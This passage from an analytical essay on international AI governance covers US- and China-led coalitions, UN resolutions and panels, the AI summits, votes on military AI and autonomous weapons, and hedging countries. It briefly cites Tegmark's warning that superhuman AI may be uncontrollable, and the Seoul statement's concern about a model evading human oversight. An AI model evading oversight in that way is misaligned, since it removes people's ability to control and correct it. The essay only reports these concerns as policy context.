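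Other critics think the attempt itself is dangerous. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another and set off an arms race. China cannot know that a coalition seeking military superiority would use it only to offer good terms. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He believes nobody yet knows how to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, so the first side to build it might be unable to control it. If he is right, a lead is useful only if the coalition stops short of building the most powerful systems or solves the control problem while it is still ahead.

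### A Chinese lead in use

China could also become the default supplier without having the best models. In *The Diplomat*, Marina Yue Zhang writes that Chinese companies are short of advanced chips but quick to release open-weight models and put them to use. Chinese AI is spreading in developing countries through cloud deals, telemedicine pilots and smart-city projects as part of the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of building digital infrastructure abroad. She compares this to electric cars and solar panels, where China succeeded through scale and a whole industry of suppliers rather than any single product. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies are also expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America.

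The people who predict a Chinese victory are mostly foreigners who want their own governments to prevent it. Zhang expects "two partly incompatible ecosystems", in which China may have an advantage in spreading AI even if it stays behind at the frontier, because its models need only be cheap and good enough. That advantage may not last, since a government that chose a Chinese model for its price can drop it for the same reason. Spreading AI also requires chips, and China still depended on foreign ones when she wrote. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had gone back to training on Nvidia's chips after failed runs on Huawei's.

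China makes most of the world's solar panels, but importing countries still decide who may connect them to the grid, what subsidies they get and what tariffs they face. AI models differ from solar panels because they can carry rules about speech, as the Chinese standard for training data shows. But a company that publishes its model's weights gives up much of its control, because it can't switch off downloaded copies and users can retrain them. Michael Depp of CNAS has suggested that the US government support companies, non-profits and hobbyists who release Chinese models with the censorship trained out. Wong and Fedasiuk found that removing the censorship takes more than deleting the basic filters. Most users will probably use the models unchanged. Wide adoption of Chinese models would therefore give China some influence over what people read, but little over what their governments require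 of AI.

### What would count as winning

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in Foreign Affairs, contends that no government or company in the race has a clear idea of what winning looks like or what geopolitical returns it would bring. Krishnan's count of tokens is measurable but has no endpoint, and a country with most of the world's AI use one year could lose that share the next. Amodei's version ends when the adversary stops competing, but that depends on a decision in Beijing. The article also warns that if Washington keeps tightening its controls, a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a conflict there would threaten the supply on which the American lead depends.

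If the United States won the AI race, it would still have to decide which rules to set. Amodei wants governments to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market, while Trump opposes anything that might "stifle" the technology, and the United States could have the same chips and market share under either policy. Even after 1991, when it was further ahead of its rivals than it is now, China and Russia did not fully join the order it led. A lead in AI would have to achieve more than that for the rest of the world to have only one set of rules to follow.

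## The view that one worldwide framework is still possible

Governments could also negotiate one set of rules, without waiting for one country to win. UN officials, the European Union and many developing countries favour this route, partly because AI's risks cross borders. An AI agent can break into a hospital's computer systems in a country whose government has never heard of the agent. People around the world can download an open-weight model within hours of its release. A strict national law therefore only partly protects a country's citizens. In February 2026 Spain's representative told the General Assembly that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

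The UN also has 193 member states, including both the United States and China, so a framework there would be international in Mearsheimer's sense, while Pax Silica and WAICO are bounded. Supporters of a UN framework also see it as a matter of fairness. In a press release reproduced in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), UN organisers argue that countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

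A last argument is that rival institutions invite forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is likely to give it the answer it wants, or founds a new one. Two blocs competing for members have a reason to impose few obligations on them. The AI Opportunity Statement, which promises a "pro-growth regulatory environment", might be an early attempt to attract members this way.

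### One institution or many

These arguments show why a worldwide framework would be useful, but a single institution also has drawbacks. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to examine the benefits and drawbacks of centralisation, which they treat as a matter of degree. Trade is close to fully centralised because the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most of it, while environmental policy is spread across hundreds of separate treaties.

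The best argument they find for centralising is that a single body can have more power. The WTO is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without a central body, agreements can work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree an amendment to address them. Something similar could happen with AI if one body promoted open-weight models to help poorer countries while another tried to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Separate bodies are also expensive because each needs its own staff and machine-learning experts, and small states and campaign groups can't afford to send people to every meeting.

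Cihon and colleagues counter that large negotiations are slow. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree a cut of 38 per cent. Talks on new technologies are even harder when a few states have far more at stake and know far more about the subject than the rest, as with AI. A central body can also be fragile. Lobbyists have only one institution to influence, a public failure discredits the whole effort, and a body that survives without achieving anything can block a better one.

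They call another drawback the dilemma of breadth and depth. Large numbers of states rarely accept demanding obligations, so an agreement that many join usually has to require little of each. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for national pledges with few legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States still announced its withdrawal later.

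In their account, forum shopping can help as well as hurt. It usually favours the strong, as when rich countries moved the dispute over intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing states. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums when talks stalled, which produced the Ottawa treaty. Separate institutions also sometimes converge, as the many trade agreements that preceded the WTO did, though this took decades.

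Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body with a manageable subject could do good, but that a badly designed one might be worse than none. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the various bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. Their warning that the real problem might be geopolitical has held up well. They reasoned that the WTO and the International Monetary Fund were powerful partly because the United States backed them.

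### Two resolutions, a panel and a Dialogue

The American and Chinese governments both began by working through the UN. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that it passed without a vote and had more than 120 co-sponsors. According to the Morning Star, China was one of them. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries to build AI capacity. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ* (2026) reports that 140 countries supported it, and the United States did not oppose it. Neither resolution is binding, but they show that in the spring and summer of 2024, under President Biden, each government could accept a text the other had written.

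In August 2025 the Assembly went on to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that this resolution also passed by consensus. The United States cast the only vote against another text at the same meeting, so its delegates were willing to object alone, but they let the AI resolution pass.

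The United States did object six months later, when the secretary-general's list of panel members came before the Assembly in February 2026, and it asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to AP (2026), and that Washington would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The vote isolated the United States from its own partners. Australia, Israel and South Korea, all founders of Pax Silica, joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel, and Britain also spoke in favour of it. However, 72 members did not vote, so the margin makes support for the panel look broader than it was.

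The panel published a preliminary report in the summer, which its members wrote in three months, according to Xinhua's *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026). The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety, and its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (IISD, 2026). The panel's job is to assess existing research, so it can tell governments what experts know but cannot propose a treaty. Guterres drew the political conclusion himself and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

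The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, examines what the governments said there. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of China and the Group of 77, the UN's large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The Turkish and Japanese statements also left out human rights. The scholars found very little about where governments might meet to stop AI from becoming a threat to peace. The recurring theme was access to the technology.

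In more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to the organisers, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments want a worldwide framework, but many want it to give them a share of the technology. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that the UN will produce rules on AI safety.

By November, even support for the new institutions seemed to be dividing the Assembly. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, proposed a resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. A committee of all member states approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the Assembly is due to consider it in plenary in December. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию* (2026) lists China, Brazil and India among those in favour, so India voted with China despite having signed Pax Silica in February.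 The sponsors had included a warning against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI, but CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) says that Western governments objected most to the passages on sharing technology. That account relies heavily on a Russian diplomat, and Western governments may also have been reluctant to vote for any Russian text.

### Who signed at the AI summits

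Outside the UN, governments have also tried to agree on AI at a series of summits that Britain started in 2023. The summit declarations are voluntary, and the list of signatories has changed each time.

| Summit | Subject of the text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
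| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading AI's benefits | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley the signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul ministers named specific severe risks, such as a model that evades human oversight, but China took part without joining the statement. By the Paris meeting the focus had moved from safety to the economy and development. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned against excessive regulation, and Britain declined to sign the statement, partly because it thought the text did not address national security enough.

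The New Delhi summit declaration had the longest list of signatories, including both the United States and China. The signatories made no enforceable commitments, and the American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, days after the United States voted against the UN panel. The Trump administration will evidently sign a worldwide text if it is about spreading AI and creates no supervisory body.

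### Military AI

Governments have discussed military AI separately, partly because the UN's Dialogue covers only civilian uses. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of meetings on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states backed a call to action, including the United States and China. About as many endorsed a blueprint at the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both refused. The next meeting will be in Nairobi in April 2027.

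At the first REAIM meeting, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, whose endorsers commit to practices such as testing military AI and keeping it within a responsible chain of command. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

The UN votes are a better record of how positions changed, because the Assembly has voted on similar texts each autumn. Members vote first in a committee and then in the full Assembly, and the two counts differ slightly.

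| UN vote | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165–2–6 | For | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (plenary) | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, 2025 (plenary) | 167–5–5 | Against | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 (committee) | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained |

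The first row comes from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the second from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The two plenary counts for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and the latest one comes from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

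Support from the rest of the world has barely changed, but the United States switched sides after Trump returned to office. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution on military AI, and a year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States explained its vote by saying that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime". The text only encouraged further discussion among states and provided for informal meetings in Geneva, so the Americans were objecting to what discussion might lead to.

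The Assembly also passed a new resolution in 2025 demanding that people keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that did not.

Governments came closest to an actual negotiation on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries, met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start work on a binding treaty. They agreed to develop an instrument over two years but left open whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons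 regulation* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

The Convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that diplomats accused the Russian delegation of dragging out the talks, while the American delegation sought a statement everyone could accept. More than a hundred states wanted new law, but the two great military powers, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred something non-binding. Several of these governments want binding rules for AI in civilian life. A month earlier, France had joined 49 other countries in calling human control over the use of force "urgent".

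The division here is mostly between countries that are developing such weapons and countries that are not, rather than between Pax Silica and WAICO, and it puts the United States on the same side as Russia. A worldwide framework for weapons therefore faces an obstacle that would exist even if the United States and China were on good terms.

### China's claim to support the UN

In July 2025, three days after Washington published its AI Action Plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. In it China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI and supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the Assembly had not yet created. Chinese diplomats have kept to that position. They voted for the panel, and at the Security Council in September 2026 they called for restrictions and close cooperation on AI safety, while the American representative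 spoke against global governance. CNews reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly.

Sceptics reply that China proposed its own organisation at the conference where it released the plan, and founded it a year later in Shanghai as WAICO. A possible answer is that WAICO's agreement refers to the UN Charter and many countries belong to both the UN and smaller groups. Still, a government that really wanted one forum would have had less reason to create a second.

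The American complaint about independence also has some basis. Panel members are supposed to serve in a personal capacity. Song Haitao, who directs an AI research institute in Shanghai, presented part of the panel's work at the Dialogue. According to Xinhua, he said that China was systematically using UN platforms to build AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua is state media and may have chosen the remark that suited it. But two of the 40 members are Chinese and two are American, so China could not control the report.

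Supporting the UN also requires little sacrifice from Beijing, because most members agree with it about access to technology. A better test is whether China accepts UN rules that would restrict it. On autonomous weapons, it abstained in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 votes in the table above. At the Geneva conference, its diplomats were among those who said they backed or could back a binding protocol, but Russia was already blocking one, so there was little risk that China would have to follow through. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a calculated ambiguity. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions have matured, but has not said when that will be.

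### Did broad signatures buy weak texts?

The conference in Geneva is the clearest case of the dilemma that Cihon and colleagues describe. Most governments there wanted a mandate for a binding treaty but gave it up to keep Russia and others in the agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that a deal reached by consensus was likely to rest on a low common denominator. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 163 states were able to call for negotiations, but the countries that matter most to the outcome did not join them.

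The summits fit the dilemma less well. The New Delhi text had the most signatories and committed them to very little, as the theory predicts. But the A Coruña text had only 35 signatories and was also voluntary, so a shorter list did not produce stricter rules. Britain did not sign the Paris text because it found it too weak on security. The strongest evidence that other factors matter is the American change of vote on military AI. The two resolutions were similar, but the government in Washington had changed between the votes.

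Weak agreements can also become stronger. Cihon and colleagues point out that the regimes for trade and the ozone layer gained members and tightened their commitments over time. Supporters of the UN process could fairly say that the time to judge it is the Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027, because the panel has produced only one report and the Dialogue has met only once. The comparison with trade and ozone is weakened by the fact that the United States helped lead both earlier efforts and now opposes this one.

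Annalena Baerbock, who was president of the General Assembly in July, no longer seems to expect a universal agreement soon. She said that finding one among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The same week, she told governments not to wait for one before protecting children from AI, and pointed to the coalitions of countries that had moved first on climate change and human rights (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Cihon and colleagues discuss a similar approach, in which a critical mass of states adopts separate agreements on parts of the problem. It could work well for deepfakes or products aimed at children, because any country with enough customers can set conditions on what companies sell there. It would do much less for frontier models, where the participation of both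 the United States and China is critical.

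## The view that most countries will deal with both sides

Most governments will never train a frontier model. They buy chips, cloud services and models from abroad, and the leading sellers are in the United States and China, which distrust each other. Some observers therefore expect most states to hedge, keeping ties with both rivals to avoid depending on either. If enough of them do, AI rules would come from a number of institutions with overlapping members and subjects, rather than from a single world body or two blocs.

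### A collection of institutions

The theory behind this view predates both coalitions. In 2023 OpenAI's founders proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear programmes, and Guterres supported the idea. By the following spring, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged that the search for a single institution had faded. It predicted a regime complex instead, meaning a set of institutions that nobody designed as a whole and none of which can overrule the others. Climate policy already works this way, with a UN convention, the Montreal Protocol, a scientific panel, several funds, a network of cities and a coalition of banks.

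The paper gives three reasons why a regime complex might suit AI. Governments have several jobs to do, such as understanding the science, widening access and regulating military uses, and one body is unlikely to be good at all of them. Separate bodies can also have separate members, so when only a few states can handle a subject, they need not wait for the other 180 or so. And a regime complex can begin with declarations and voluntary principles, whereas a treaty takes years to negotiate and may be impossible for now on many AI subjects.

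Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compare global AI policy to the internet, which has no central governing body. A loose set of organisations maintains the internet's standards and protocols, and data can take another route when one link fails. They expect some AI policy initiatives to duplicate others and some to fail, but they think governments will learn from the results and no single failure will stop the work. They admit that the internet is also a warning, because engineers had to add security and privacy protections afterwards. They think allies will cooperate most deeply with each other, and that bodies with wider membership will have less common ground.

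The Carnegie paper also warns that fragmented institutions leave gaps, make it hard to hold governments to account, and make it easier for a dissatisfied state to go forum shopping or found a rival body. It says such behavior is particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China. It cites cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers there produced extreme fragmentation. A regime complex can therefore decay into two blocs. Many institutions can exist in either case, so the test is whether rivals still take part in the same ones.

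Results on the four jobs listed in the Carnegie paper are mixed as of late 2026. Governments on both sides take part in the UN's scientific panel, the international committee that writes AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, and the Global Dialogue, where access to the technology was the main theme. There is much less cooperation on collective security, the last of the four jobs. The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel, but it covers only those two countries, and both refused to sign the latest declaration on military AI.

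### Dependence layer by layer

A more recent version of the argument starts from technology. Shkurti Özdemir argues that AI power comes from managing dependencies across the stack and has little to do with choosing sides. In her view, Pax Silica and WAICO recruit from different levels of one supply chain, not from rival ideological camps.

A government that thinks this way picks a supplier for each layer. It might run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips, in a data centre funded by Gulf investors, under a law copied from the European Union. It can do this without agreeing with Washington or Beijing about anything. It also gains some bargaining power, since each seller knows the government could buy from the other. The latest change to the American export programme makes this approach easier by letting companies get government help to sell a single layer.

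A country that uses American chips and Chinese models depends on both suppliers, and losing either could stop the whole system. Mixing suppliers protects a buyer only where a second one could take over the same layer, which is often possible for models and applications. Hedging is weakest for the most advanced chips, the layer that Washington controls. These chips come almost entirely from American designers and Taiwanese factories, so a government that loses access to them has no equivalent source.

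The membership lists only partly support the supply-chain idea. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make chips or the machines that produce them, are all in Pax Silica, while Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO, has large deposits of silica sand and nickel. But Pax Silica has also recruited mining countries, with Kazakhstan, Chile and Argentina joining in June. Countries like Indonesia may also be able to hedge without joining both groups, by doing business with both the United States and China. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that Indonesia has not signed the American declaration but appears to have bilateral arrangements with American entities.

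### Kazakhstan and the American warning

Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. On 25 June 2026 it became the first Central Asian country to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, and its government said it hoped for investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. At the Washington summit, Helberg announced plans for a joint economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Three weeks later Zhaslan Madiyev, a deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan borders China and Russia, both founding members of WAICO, so staying out would have had its own disadvantages.

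The United States has objected to countries dealing with both sides. In mid-August, Reuters reported on a State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, which relays the report, the department called a Pax Silica signature a commitment rather than a subscription and urged countries to "choose deliberately". It wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and, without naming China, ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways".

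Two headlines imply that Washington sent the letter, but the articles under them describe a draft. IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides* reports that officials might still change the wording, and The Next Web's *Pax Silica: US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI* (2026) also describes a draft. Diarra (2026), in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*, calls the letter unsent. All three accounts rely on the same Reuters report. Reuters had an undated draft and could not establish when the State Department would send it, and the department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The letter was still a draft in August, and none of these accounts shows that it was sent later.

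The State Department has since taken much the same position in public. Business Standard reported its statement that countries cannot be "trusted partners" in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in rival initiatives. This is a little softer than the draft, which objected to membership, and might leave room for a country that signs the Shanghai agreement and then does very little. Governments now know what Washington wants, whatever happened to the letter.

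It is less clear what Washington would do to a country that ignored it. About ten of the 35 governments signed only the AI Opportunity Statement and are not in Pax Silica, which has no procedure for expelling members. American officials could still hold up the projects that made joining attractive, which for Kazakhstan include the security zone and perhaps the Nvidia chips for its planned data centres. So far they do not seem to have removed Kazakhstan. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) still counted 24 signatories in September, the same total as in June. In November, UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* listed Kazakhstan among WAICO's members.

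Washington also has the quieter option of letting hedging countries stay in the outer circle while it does the serious work with fewer partners. The San Francisco Declaration looks like a step in that direction. In the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), its ten signatories call themselves "aligned partners" and affirm that the security of each depends on the vigilance of all. A government that belongs to an AI organisation with China would find that hard to sign. Kazakhstan is not among the ten, but neither are most of the wider group's other signatories, so its absence is not evidence of punishment.

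Most of the pressure to choose a side comes from the United States. China does not ask WAICO's members to stay out of anything, and its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, even invited the United States to join, according to a UA.News summary of a *South China Morning Post* report. Beijing gives up little by keeping membership open, and doing so lets Chinese diplomats blame Washington for the division. For most countries, the risk of belonging to both sides therefore depends on how much they need from the United States.

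### Singapore, Brazil and the European Union

Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. According to Mondaq, Singapore and the Philippines are the only signatories from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Singapore depends on trade and has a large chip industry and one of the world's busiest ports, so it probably wants to be part of any arrangement that decides which supply chains count as trusted.

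Singapore has not joined WAICO, but it uses both Chinese and American technology. In 2025 AI Singapore, the national AI programme, released a version of its language model for Southeast Asia built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier versions used American models. Washington's pressure on Singapore has concerned chips. The Commerce Department was extending licence requirements to Singapore and other countries even while it promoted American exports, and Singapore was not exempted although it had signed everything Washington offered.

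Brazil, by contrast, was a founding member of WAICO and has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* describes this as a hedge, because Brazil is also advancing an AI bill, PL 2338, that follows the EU's risk-based approach, and is still courting Western technology and capital. An automated newsroom wrote the article, so its interpretation deserves some caution, but the Brazilian Senate did pass the bill in December 2024. Brazil seems to want cheap access to AI, a say in a new organisation while its rules are still unwritten, and laws of its own choosing.

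The pressure on Brazil has come through trade. Brazil and the United States quarrelled over tariffs throughout 2026, and Brazil was also on the Commerce Department's list for chip licences. That may have made WAICO more attractive, since a country already in dispute with Washington has less to lose by antagonising it. Argentina and Chile, which both joined Pax Silica, evidently judged their interests differently. Brazil's main difficulty may come later. The Rio Times points out that an audit or certificate that one bloc accepts may not count in the other, so a company operating in Brazil might one day have to satisfy both a law modelled on Europe's and WAICO standards, which do not yet exist.

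The European Union is hedging differently, by using the American coalition to secure supplies while trying to depend less on other countries, presumably including the United States. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June and described the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". It had just adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's semiconductor supply. No EU country has joined WAICO.

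Helberg dislikes that vocabulary. According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*, he prefers "innovation sovereignty" to the "digital sovereignty" that some multilateral forums promote, which he thinks risks "synchronized mediocrity". He was criticizing the UN's Global Digital Compact, a set of principles on digital technology, but the criticism applies equally to the EU. The EU's plan also has a practical weakness. A commentary in the Italian newspaper La Verità, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, calls it an unattainable dream for Europe to end its dependence on both powers while it lacks its own chips, infrastructure and models. That is too pessimistic about chips, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that every advanced chip factory needs, but it is fair about models and cloud services.

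Of these four, only Kazakhstan hedged by joining both organisations. Singapore mixes technology from different sources, Brazil mixes rules and partners, and the EU hopes to avoid depending on anyone. If all of this counts as hedging, so does almost anything short of complete loyalty, and the claim that most countries will hedge becomes nearly impossible to disprove. A stricter version would predict that governments keep buying from both sides even when one threatens a penalty. Kazakhstan has met that standard for a few months. The other three have not been tested, because none belongs to both bodies.

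### How much overlap chance would produce

Four cases can be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at the full lists as well. Pax Silica had 24 signatories in September, and WAICO had 38 in November, according to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman whom La Verità quotes. Suppose that each list were a random draw from the world's roughly 194 states. Any given Pax Silica signatory would then have a 38 in 194 chance of also being in WAICO, just under 20 per cent. Across 24 signatories, the expected number in both is

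24 × 38 ÷ 194 ≈ 4.7.

In August, only one country, Kazakhstan, was reported to be on both lists. Two random lists of these sizes would share one member or none about 3 per cent of the time.

The inputs are slightly uncertain. ITIF counts 25 signatories, not 24, and one of them is the EU, which is not a state. The United States and China were also never likely to join each other's organisation. Excluding the EU and the two founders leaves 22 and 37 members among 192 states, which lowers the expected overlap to 4.2 and raises the chance of seeing one or none to about 5 per cent. The conclusion is still that governments did not join at random.

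Nobody thought they did, so the useful question is what sorted them. Much of the answer is old alliances. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) and Startmag between them name 22 states that have signed. Thirteen of these are members of NATO or the EU, or are Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines or Israel. Apparently no country in this wider group of about forty has joined WAICO. If we set the whole group aside, along with China, nine Pax Silica signatories remain:

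- Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama in Latin America
- India, Kazakhstan and Singapore in Asia
- Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the Gulf

These nine countries are among about 150 states, 37 of which are in WAICO. If membership in the two organisations were unrelated, about two of the nine would be expected to belong to both, and the chance of one or none doing so would be roughly three in ten. A single shared member outside the American alliance system is therefore unremarkable. Nine countries are too few to prove that joining one body has no effect on joining the other, but they give no good evidence that it does.

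This matters for the two-orders view because it suggests that the AI coalitions mostly reflect older divisions between countries. Germany and Japan were not going to join a Chinese-led organisation in its first months, whatever its subject. A better sign of a new AI order would be countries that used to avoid choosing sides, such as India or the Emirates, committing to only one. Both have so far stayed out of WAICO, which could mean that they have chosen Washington or that they are waiting to see what the organisation becomes.

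Twenty-nine states signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, and Fudan University records eight more on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. So 37 of the eventual 38 had signed at least two weeks before Reuters reported on the draft letter. The report therefore cannot have caused the sorting of countries, although American diplomats may have made the letter's point in private earlier. The report may have had some effect since then. WAICO's total did not change between August and November, perhaps because hesitant governments are waiting, or because the keenest ones had already signed.

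These counts are also a poor guide to whose technology a country uses. The Pax Silica Declaration is not binding, and signing the WAICO agreement does not commit a state to membership until it ratifies. The counts also give India and Costa Rica the same weight. Singapore could build on a Chinese model while belonging only to the American coalition, and every Pax Silica signatory that buys electronics depends on minerals that China refines. The number of countries in both groups could stay at one while most of the world used American chips and Chinese models together, or it could rise to twenty while each country bought everything from a single supplier.

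IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) mentions reports that other countries may follow Kazakhstan in joining both. So far, however, well over a hundred states have signed neither founding text, even if the Commission's signature counts for all 27 EU members. Some may not have been invited to join Pax Silica, but WAICO is open to any state, so most of these states could have joined at least one. They may be staying out to hedge, or they may not think either is worth the trouble of joining.

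## The view that rivals will share a few safety rules

Regardless of how other governments align, American and Chinese companies build most of the world's most capable AI models, and a serious accident with one of them could harm both countries. Some people therefore expect the two powers to compete over chips, customers and standards while agreeing on a few rules to prevent a catastrophe. In Mearsheimer's terms, there would be two bounded orders with a thin common order between them. This would not require either side to win or the UN to succeed, but Washington and Beijing would each have to decide that a few dangers matter more than their rivalry.

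### Why rivals might need rules

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made this case in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in October 2023. They started from the nuclear age, when American and Soviet leaders accepted some limits on their competition because an unlimited one could have destroyed both countries. They did not think governments could simply copy nuclear arms control, because private companies build AI, it consists largely of software that is easy to copy and hard to count, and it changes faster than diplomats work. But only the United States and China then had the talent and computing power to train the most advanced models, so they thought the two governments could set limits before the technology spread. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to begin by telling each other how they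 saw the dangers and what they were doing about them at home, with a wider international order for AI to follow.

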